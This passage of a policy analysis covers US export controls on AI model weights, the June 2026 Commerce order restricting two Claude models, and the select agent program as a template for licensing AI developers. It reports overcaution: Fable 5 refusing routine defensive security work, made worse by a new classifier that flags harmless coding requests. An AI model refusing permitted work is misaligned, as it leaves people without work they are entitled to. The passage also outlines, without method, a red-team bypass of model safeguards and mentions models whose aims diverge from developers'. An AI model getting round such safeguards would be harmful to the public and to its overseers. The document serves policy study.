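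This arrangement resembles the cybersecurity approach, since the government sets a prohibition and leaves each company to work out how to comply. It is also the closest existing parallel to the situation of a frontier AI laboratory, where many of the leading researchers are foreign nationals. Experience with chips suggests that a strict deemed-export rule for AI would meet strong resistance from within the government as well as from companies.

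### What supporters see in export control

One argument for export control is that BIS already has licensing officers, investigators, a list of controlled items and decades of experience in deciding what counts as a transfer of knowledge, all of which a new AI licensing agency would have to build from scratch. According to GAO, BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, though it lacked a long-term workforce plan.

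Export law also lets officials judge individual transactions. A rule on model weights could allow a developer to send them to a hospital network in Japan but not to a military laboratory elsewhere. Most proposals for AI regulation focus on the developer and the model more than on the recipient. Supporters can add that the EAR, unlike ordinary domestic law, apply abroad, because American items remain subject to them after leaving the country.

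Export controls also carry the threat of punishment, which voluntary frameworks lack. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. BIS can also act quickly. For some foreign-made items, it can notify a single company that a licence is necessary, even orally if written notice follows within two working days.

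These are real advantages over a framework that a company can adopt on its own terms, but the enforcement record mostly concerns physical goods. The cases BIS highlights in its 2025 report involve chip-making equipment, servers, and design software and hardware that went to foreign companies. In the same fiscal year, its officers carried out 1,840 checks on how recipients were using exports, nearly all after shipment. An inspector can visit a factory to see whether a machine is still there, but has no comparable way to check what an engineer remembers or whether someone has copied a file. Model weights are files, so enforcing export controls on them would probably depend on the developer's own security and records.

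Speed is another difficulty. A classification system works best when the listed items change slowly, and an official ruling that takes 201 days could come after the developer has released the model's successor. BIS can act faster by writing a rule, as it did for model weights in January 2025.

### Classification 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the last week of the Biden administration, was the first attempt at a general export rule for model weights. It created classification 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of ability because it could set a threshold in advance without testing each model.

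The classification covered closed-weight models but not open-weight ones, in keeping with the exclusion for published information. The rule required a licence to export covered models to any country, with exceptions for some trusted recipients. Much as in the chip rules, BIS seems not to have required a licence when a company released weights to foreign employees inside the United States. That would have left the same insider risk that had worried the inspector general.

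The rule also covered models developed abroad. If a foreign developer produced 4E091 weights using advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, whatever their destination. So did versions that had been fine-tuned, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely. A European developer could therefore have needed US government permission to send its own model to a customer in Asia.

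Companies never had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but its main requirements were not due to apply until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Officials called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The press release left the regulation itself in place.

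The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect despite the department's promise not to enforce it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026) concluded that the promise was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might take a different view. Also in May 2026, BIS clarified that the pause did not extend to its older chip controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that companies still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

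BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091, a general control on model weights, from the control list. The control had been listed for 22 months, including when the government issued its June 2026 order on the Claude models, but BIS had never enforced it. The episode therefore provides no evidence on whether such a control would keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, or what it would cost. One administration wrote the rule without new legislation and the next suspended it with a press release, which shows that the speed supporters value in imposing controls also applies to removing them.

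### Controlling remote computing through chips

The rule that ended 4E091 also deals with a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent time on them in a data centre abroad and train a model over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tries to prevent this by controlling the chips that supply the computing power.

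An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS considers applications case by case. It made an exception for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use, because BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat.

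Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. BIS counts data centres that work as a linked system together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting chips between buildings.

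The licence requirement also continues after delivery. For example, if a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and two years later starts renting a large share of them to a Chinese AI developer, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that already provided such services had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements contestable. To limit smuggling, BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that meet reporting conditions.

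This is a clever way to control a service through a law that mainly covers items. BIS does not have to decide whether renting out a computer is an export, because the chip is subject to the EAR wherever it goes and its owner is responsible for how it is used. The method depends on owners knowing who their customers are and who ultimately controls them, and on BIS being able to detect owners who are mistaken or dishonest.

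The November rule may slow Chinese companies' training of powerful models, some of which could have dangerous capabilities, but it does not control the finished models. An American developer with a model that could help make a biological weapon no longer has a specific classification to consult before sending the weights abroad. Unpublished weights in the United States presumably remain subject to the EAR, so BIS could still restrict them, but only through a new rule or an order to a particular company.

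## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

In June 2026, five months before it removed 4E091, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing two of its new Claude models to any foreign person. Customers used these models over the internet and never received the weights, so the order tested whether export law can control the use of a model as well as the transfer of a copy.

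### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in its Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would presumably have had access to much the same abilities.

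The government tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Within days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws.

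At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its main requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Foreign persons included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

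The letter did not bar Americans from using either model. But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Anthropic staff and officials then met almost daily. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under export control. For a few days, some customers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer model safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use the more protected Fable 5. This makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who the user is.

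Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

### The letter's two legal grounds

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that a stated transfer needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters dealt with particular customers, and wider public rules often followed. A letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that it also doesn't need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026).

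The tool was familiar, but nobody had used it to restrict all foreign persons worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be right about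 is-informed letters in general, but it does not obviously answer the question about section 4817.

The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for specific transactions when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The government gave this risk as its reason in Lutnick's letter, which warned that such users could deploy the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis.

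A rule about a few countries is an odd basis for a restriction that also covered people in Norway. The department could argue that Chinese or Russian agents can open accounts from anywhere, but that is true of most online services. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

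It is also unclear what item the department was controlling. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology also has to be information needed for some other item, and the letter named none. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996. Lutnick's letter did not rely on 4E091, the unenforced classification for model weights. That classification would have done little to restrict customers who never receive the weights.

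### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server in the United States and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The department's position requires this exchange to count as an export of the model. If the programmer were a Canadian visiting Chicago, the same exchange would have to count as a deemed export, and therefore as a "release" of technology.

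BIS had addressed similar questions in three advisory opinions that the software industry widely relies on. BIS (2009) considered companies that rent computing power to customers who supply their own data. It concluded that the service was outside the EAR because the provider sent customers no goods, software or technology. It also concluded that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. BIS added that the EAR's restriction on supporting chemical or biological weapons would still apply to a provider that knew its service would directly assist work on those weapons. This restriction depends on purpose and knowledge, so it might suit a hosted model better than a rule based on citizenship.

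The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with foreign staff. As DeButts (2014) summarises it, a cloud company makes no deemed export when a foreign employee maintains servers that hold customers' files, though the employee might still need a licence to see other controlled technology. Anthropic's model weights are its own property rather than customers' files, so this opinion gives the company little protection if its foreign engineers can see the weights.

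The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerns customers who used software on a provider's servers without downloading it, which is similar to using a hosted model. BIS found no export of software and therefore no reason to require a licence, even for some encryption software that would have needed one if foreign government users had downloaded it. But it noted that there "may be export of technology in this context".

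These opinions favour Anthropic, though they leave some room for argument. Each one applies only to the facts a company described to BIS, and none of those companies offered a service that generated new technical advice. If a foreign user got instructions from a model for building a controlled item, the instructions themselves might count as technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar view from the rules on release. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The essay predicts that the department will cite distillation in reply, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object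 code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, recover source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model a release.

The essay is less persuasive when it suggests that Anthropic could use the exclusion for published software. Anthropic's best argument about release depends on customers never having received the model. If they never received it, it is hard to see how the company had published it.

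Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the order's legal framework at least "facially plausible" but distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees with access to them, and any foreign recipient of a copy | It would not affect ordinary users |
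| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technology | Someone has to connect each answer to a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Users receive neither weights nor source code |

Existing law best supports a control on model weights. A control on answers is arguable, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers. The order covered any use of the models, which was its broadest restriction and the one with the weakest legal basis. Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

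The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), and the Senate has a companion bill. Supporters such as FDD Action, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), want it to close the same gap in the chip controls that BIS's November rule addresses.

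US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would make remote access a separate category alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. It would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. This wording is broad enough to include hosted models.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 does not establish what Congress meant in 2018. The bill would resolve the question for the future but change little else about the process. It would require the department to keep congressional committees informed of planned regulations, but would not give companies a right to be given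 reasons or a hearing.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic lists for this test could do the same, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the reported method added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and an order to Anthropic did not cover the other companies' models.

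The tests come from the company that wanted the restrictions lifted, but outside opinion gave them some support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and said BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He did not say what the evaluation had found.

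The government has a better argument than the flaws in the report. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says the report convinced officials that more serious bypasses would soon follow. Because Fable 5 has Mythos 5's underlying abilities, a general bypass would be far more dangerous than this narrow one. Anthropic itself said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that someone would probably find such a bypass eventually. It was relying on several layers of protection to make one expensive to develop and quick to detect.

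Officials therefore reasonably worried about the next bypass, though their evidence concerned a minor one. Anthropic replied that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop. That seems right as long as no developer can make a model that resists every bypass. A workable rule would need some measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

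To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much routine defensive work.

When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The fix may have made Fable 5 harder to misuse, but it probably did little to keep anyone from using a model to find those flaws. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's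 own testers thought highly of safeguards that its Secretary had found inadequate.

### Speed and reach against precision

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. This episode suggests that hosted models are an exception, because the developer is itself a chokepoint. One letter made a model unavailable worldwide within hours. No licensing system that starts with an application could have been used so quickly against a product already on sale. The letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had openly released the weights three days earlier.

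The order was much less precise. It restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could lawfully have used Fable 5, but a hospital's security team in Canada could not. In practice both lost access, because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Americans whom the order did not cover and allied organisations abroad lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws in their own software. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department took two weeks to correct this.

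The department also gave Anthropic little notice and few reasons. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. The four House members asked for the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of the person who would decide.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and said that industry needed clear and consistent rules. Just Security agreed that private orders leave the public uninformed, but noted that the department may have no other option unless the government is willing to consider wider safety regulation. A White House order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process for reviewing new models.

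Secrecy also made it hard to rule out retaliation. Earlier in the year the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. But in late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the department was treating similar models the same way.

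### A negotiated end with no ruling

The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

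Anthropic also publicly promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their protections, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments might be sensible as a general rule for developers, but they apply to only one company, which accepted them while its two best products were restricted.

The only lawsuit over the order, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, ended without a ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export, or on either of the department's legal grounds. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, and asking a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana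 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, its lawyers' firm.

The department still claims the power. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the voluntary process. Lutnick's June letter had threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. A developer that received a similar letter would risk those penalties if it kept serving foreign customers while challenging the order, so most would probably switch the model off first, as Anthropic did.

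## The case for licensing holders, as the select agent program does

The June order restricted who could receive two Claude models, but Anthropic could still keep them and let its American staff use them. The US select agent program also regulates possession, so laboratories generally have to register even for a vial that never leaves the building. Supporters of AI licensing want a similar requirement for the companies that develop the most capable models.

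### From transfer to possession

The program began in 1996 as a control on transfers. Someone in the United States had unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their movement, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began registering the laboratories that transferred them. Laboratories that held agents without transferring them did not have to register.

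In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The government had no systematic record of which laboratories held the bacterium, as the National Academies noted in a review of the scientific evidence. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks, was the first law to deal with possession of select agents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. It barred certain people, including some with criminal records, from possessing them. A second law in 2002 extended registration to any laboratory that possesses or uses a listed agent, and gave the Agriculture Department matching powers over diseases of animals and plants.

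The last big change created a stricter class, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. GAO traces the change to a presidential order of July 2010, which led to new rules in October 2012, and does not name an incident that prompted it. But the Justice Department had closed the anthrax case earlier in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins had acted alone, and officials probably had that case in mind. Ivins was a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, according to the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case*.

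US control of AI models is at best where control of pathogens was in 1996. It applies to transfers, so a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself generally needs no permission.

### What a laboratory has to do

When a university microbiologist wants to test a vaccine against plague, a Tier 1 agent, the university applies for registration, listing the agent, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It names a responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance. The FBI then searches each person's records for grounds to refuse access, such as a serious conviction, unlawful immigration status or illegal drug use. Clearance lasts three years.

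The university also writes a security plan against theft and unauthorised access, a biosafety plan against accidental infection, and an incident response plan. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. They return at least every three years for the renewal and at least once in between, often unannounced. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the program's lessons for AI, reports that one researcher was facing a year's wait for registration.

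The certificate covers particular agents and work. If the microbiologist wants to add a second pathogen or start a new line of research, the university has to amend its registration. To get the plague bacterium from another laboratory, the university needs approval for the shipment, and that laboratory may send the bacterium only to a registered recipient.

Some experiments require separate permission. These include making a listed agent resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control, and some work with genes for the most lethal toxins or with hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. Between January 2014 and December 2021, the CDC's side of the program received 113 requests for experiments that might fall into these categories. It found that 20 did and refused 8 of those, according to figures that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite.

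If a vial goes missing or someone pricks a finger on a contaminated needle, the university must report it immediately. The program can ask for a corrective plan, suspend all or part of the registration, or revoke it. If the registration is revoked, the laboratory must stop work with the agents at once. In 2017, GAO reported that the maximum civil penalty for a laboratory was $500,000 per violation. Criminal cases could bring up to five years in prison.

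The Federal Select Agent Program gives these totals for 2024, the latest year with full figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered bodies | 230 |
| People cleared for access | 8,902 |
| People refused access | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Amendments approved after review | 960 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

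The losses and releases were less alarming than they sound. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, such as destroying a sample without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the ninth. Releases include spills and needle injuries inside a laboratory. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases, often probably because staff handled a patient's sample before they knew what was in it. In all, 945 people received check-ups or treatment, and none became ill.

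### Has the program reduced harm?

The program reports no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illnesses among the general public from work with select agents in registered laboratories since 2003. That is a good record, but such accidents were presumably rare before 2003 too, and there is no comparison group.

From 2003 to 2016, when it had roughly 300 registrants, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations for violations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a fairly high proportion and infer that some risky laboratories would have carried on without the program. The suspensions and revocations show that officials are willing to stop a laboratory's work, but we don't know whether any of the ten would have caused an outbreak. The eight refused experiments are probably better evidence, because scientists had proposed specific work that officials judged could compromise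 disease control, and would presumably have done at least some of it if allowed.

GAO's 2017 review was more critical. The CDC and the Agriculture Department both run laboratories that their own staff regulate, and only one of the ten suspended or revoked registrations belonged to a federal laboratory. The program had also not worked out which activities were riskiest, so it could not be sure inspectors were focusing on them. GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. The program now uses each laboratory's agents, size and compliance record to decide where to inspect, and the two agencies lead the inspections of each other's laboratories.

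The select agent rules can fail even when nobody means to break them. From 2004 to 2015, a military laboratory in Utah accidentally made 575 shipments of live anthrax bacteria to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world, according to GAO. Scientists often inactivate a pathogen before sharing it, killing it while keeping the features they want to study. The Utah laboratory believed it had done this, so it did not treat the shipments as transfers of a select agent. GAO's earlier report *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found 11 cases of incomplete inactivation since 2003, in addition to the 10 that the program had counted. An AI regulator would face much the same problem if a developer released a model in the mistaken belief that training had removed a dangerous ability.

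The anthrax letters raise a different difficulty, because the FBI traced them to Ivins, a trusted Army scientist whom a licensing scheme would probably have approved. He died before any trial, and the National Academies pointed out limits in the genetic evidence, so some doubt remains about the FBI's conclusion. If that conclusion is right, a check for past convictions would have been unlikely to stop him. The Tier 1 rules are meant to address this by requiring laboratories to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Registration also gives investigators a list of laboratories to visit after an attack, which they did not have in 2001.

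The program has also made research more expensive. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. Before 2002, every $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax, but afterwards only 3, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* reports an overall two- to fivefold increase in the cost of a paper.

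The laws were probably only part of the reason. Funding for biodefence grew quickly after the letters, and a field that receives a lot of money at once often gets less from each extra dollar. The total numbers of papers and researchers rose. But about 40% of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on the required security upgrades. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report this figure, along with a literature review that found contradictory evidence on whether the program has held back innovation.

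### A list of known dangers

The select agent list had 66 entries in 2017. Nearly all were organisms or toxins found in nature, with a few exceptions such as the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. A scientist who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous generally doesn't need to register.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya see this as a major weakness, because engineered pathogens pose the greatest risk of a global catastrophe. Officials have received several proposals to base the program more on risk but have not implemented them. The reasons are unclear but may include a shortage of staff to do the assessments. The National Academies explain that the PATRIOT Act does make it illegal to possess any biological agent, even an engineered one, for an improper reason. That would cover a terrorist but not a careless scientist with a legitimate aim.

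Canada's system is broader. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, officials there could not find out which laboratories were working with samples of the virus, because no law required laboratories to tell them. Under an act that came fully into force in 2015, Canada now licenses work with thousands of pathogens, GAO reports. The requirements depend on the risk:

- For the most dangerous pathogens, a licence generally lasts one year, with at least one inspection in that time.
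- For the next level down, it lasts three years, and the regulator aims to inspect at least once.
- For the lowest level that needs a licence, it lasts five years, and inspectors may never visit.

Canadian research scientists must also submit a plan for managing risk. The scheme covers newly engineered pathogens, and according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, applicants must consider the risks of the experiment and of using and publishing its results. Canada still keeps a list of agents that raise particular security concerns and applies stricter rules to them.

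This looks like the better design, though neither GAO nor Anderson-Samways and Acharya show that Canadian laboratories have fewer accidents. It is harder for officials, who have to judge whether a plan is adequate, while an American inspector could often work from a checklist. Canadian and British inspectors also spend less time counting vials, because their regulators had not found that strict inventories reduced safety risks. Counting copies would be even less useful for AI, because anyone with access to a file can copy it.

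The United States has since moved towards rules based on risk, but through research funding. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal support for work that might make pathogens more dangerous and called for a new policy. The White House missed the deadline for that policy, as Reason (2025) reported, and released it in July 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous research by what it might produce, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, does more harm or resists treatment, if the result could have serious consequences for society. It replaces earlier policies that used a limited list of pathogens, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Federal agencies may not fund such work, and an independent body reviews proposals that come close to it. An institution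 that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

The policy leaves the select agent rules in place. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. The government encourages laboratories without federal funding to comply but does not require it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order also called for a strategy on privately funded research. But according to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

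A private laboratory that engineers a new pathogen with its own money can therefore fall outside both sets of rules. Conditions on federal grants would likewise barely affect the leading AI companies, because investors and customers pay for their research. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. It does tell the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in the life sciences (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

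### Licensing the development of AI

Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that a licence for AI should cover the development of high-risk systems as well as their release. A select agent is dangerous even if nobody intends to release it, because it can infect a worker or be stolen. Similarly, someone could steal or leak a model with a dangerous capability as soon as it exists. More speculatively, a model whose aims differ from those of its developers might cause harm during training. A licence that applied only at release would come too late in these cases.

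They would require licences only for high-risk work, so most AI developers would never need one. Like the Canadian system, theirs would set fixed requirements for known dangers and assess the rest case by case. They suggest that development might need to slow or pause if assessors could not tell whether a risk was acceptable. They doubt whether the government could hire enough AI experts as inspectors. They also acknowledge that some of their lessons come from general arguments about regulation, with the select agent program serving mainly as an example.

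The program's main steps would translate to AI roughly as follows:

| Step | Plague laboratory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Lists the agent, rooms and planned work | Lists the models, data centres and planned training |
| People | The FBI checks everyone with access to the bacterium | The FBI checks staff who can copy or retrain the weights |
| Plans | Theft, infection and incidents | Theft, misuse by staff and loss of control over a model |
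| Transfer | Approval for each shipment, to registered bodies only | Approval before another registered body gets the weights |
| Restricted experiments | Making the bacterium resistant to a drug | Training a model to be better at designing pathogens |
| Incident reports | Losses, thefts and releases | Leaks, thefts and serious bypasses of model safeguards |
| Suspension | Stop all work with the agent | Stop running the model, even internally |

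The rule on transfers would close the gap that export law leaves for published weights. The weights of a licensed model could go only to registered recipients, so a company could not post them online for anyone to download.

Licensing would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which export law covers only if a copy goes abroad or a foreign employee gets access. The company would need a licence even before it had any customers. It would have to tell the government that the model existed, say who could use it and for what, and admit inspectors. If companies keep their most capable models internal, rules that apply only from release will miss them.

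### How models differ from pathogens

The comparison works best for AI developers, because there are few of them. The select agent program oversees 230 registered organisations and about 8,900 people, and far fewer than 230 companies train leading AI models. A government could probably register all of these companies and vet the staff who handle the model weights. Checking each of their customers would be a different kind of task, because there are many more of them. The select agent program has few applicants to check, since hardly anyone outside research and diagnosis needs plague bacteria. Only three organisations applied to join in 2024.

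Pathogen holders also have different incentives from AI developers. Nearly 80% of the registered bodies are universities or government organisations, and most presumably don't depend on selling access to pathogens. An AI developer earns its revenue by giving people access to its models. A licence that kept a model inside the company would cost the developer revenue, so it would have good reason to argue that the model was less dangerous than it looked.

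Models are also harder to get rid of than pathogens. A laboratory that leaves the program must document that it has destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered body, and an inspector can check the freezers. An AI company can delete its weights, but an inspector cannot easily rule out another copy on a backup drive. If the company still has its data, code and chips, it can train a similar model. Accounting for pathogens is imperfect too, as in 2014, when the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus.

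Suspending a licence could still be effective against a company that wants to stay in business. Running a very large model takes a lot of hardware, and many employees would know if the company defied the order. Suspension would do nothing about a copy that someone had already stolen.

Timing is also a problem, because a laboratory usually knows in advance that it will receive plague bacteria, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it. The licensing requirement would therefore have to depend on something known before training, such as the planned size of the training run.

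Decisions would also have to be much faster. One application the select agent program approved in 2024 dated from 2019, and in those five years OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. Licensing the company and requiring it to notify the government of each new model would probably be more practical than licensing every model separately.

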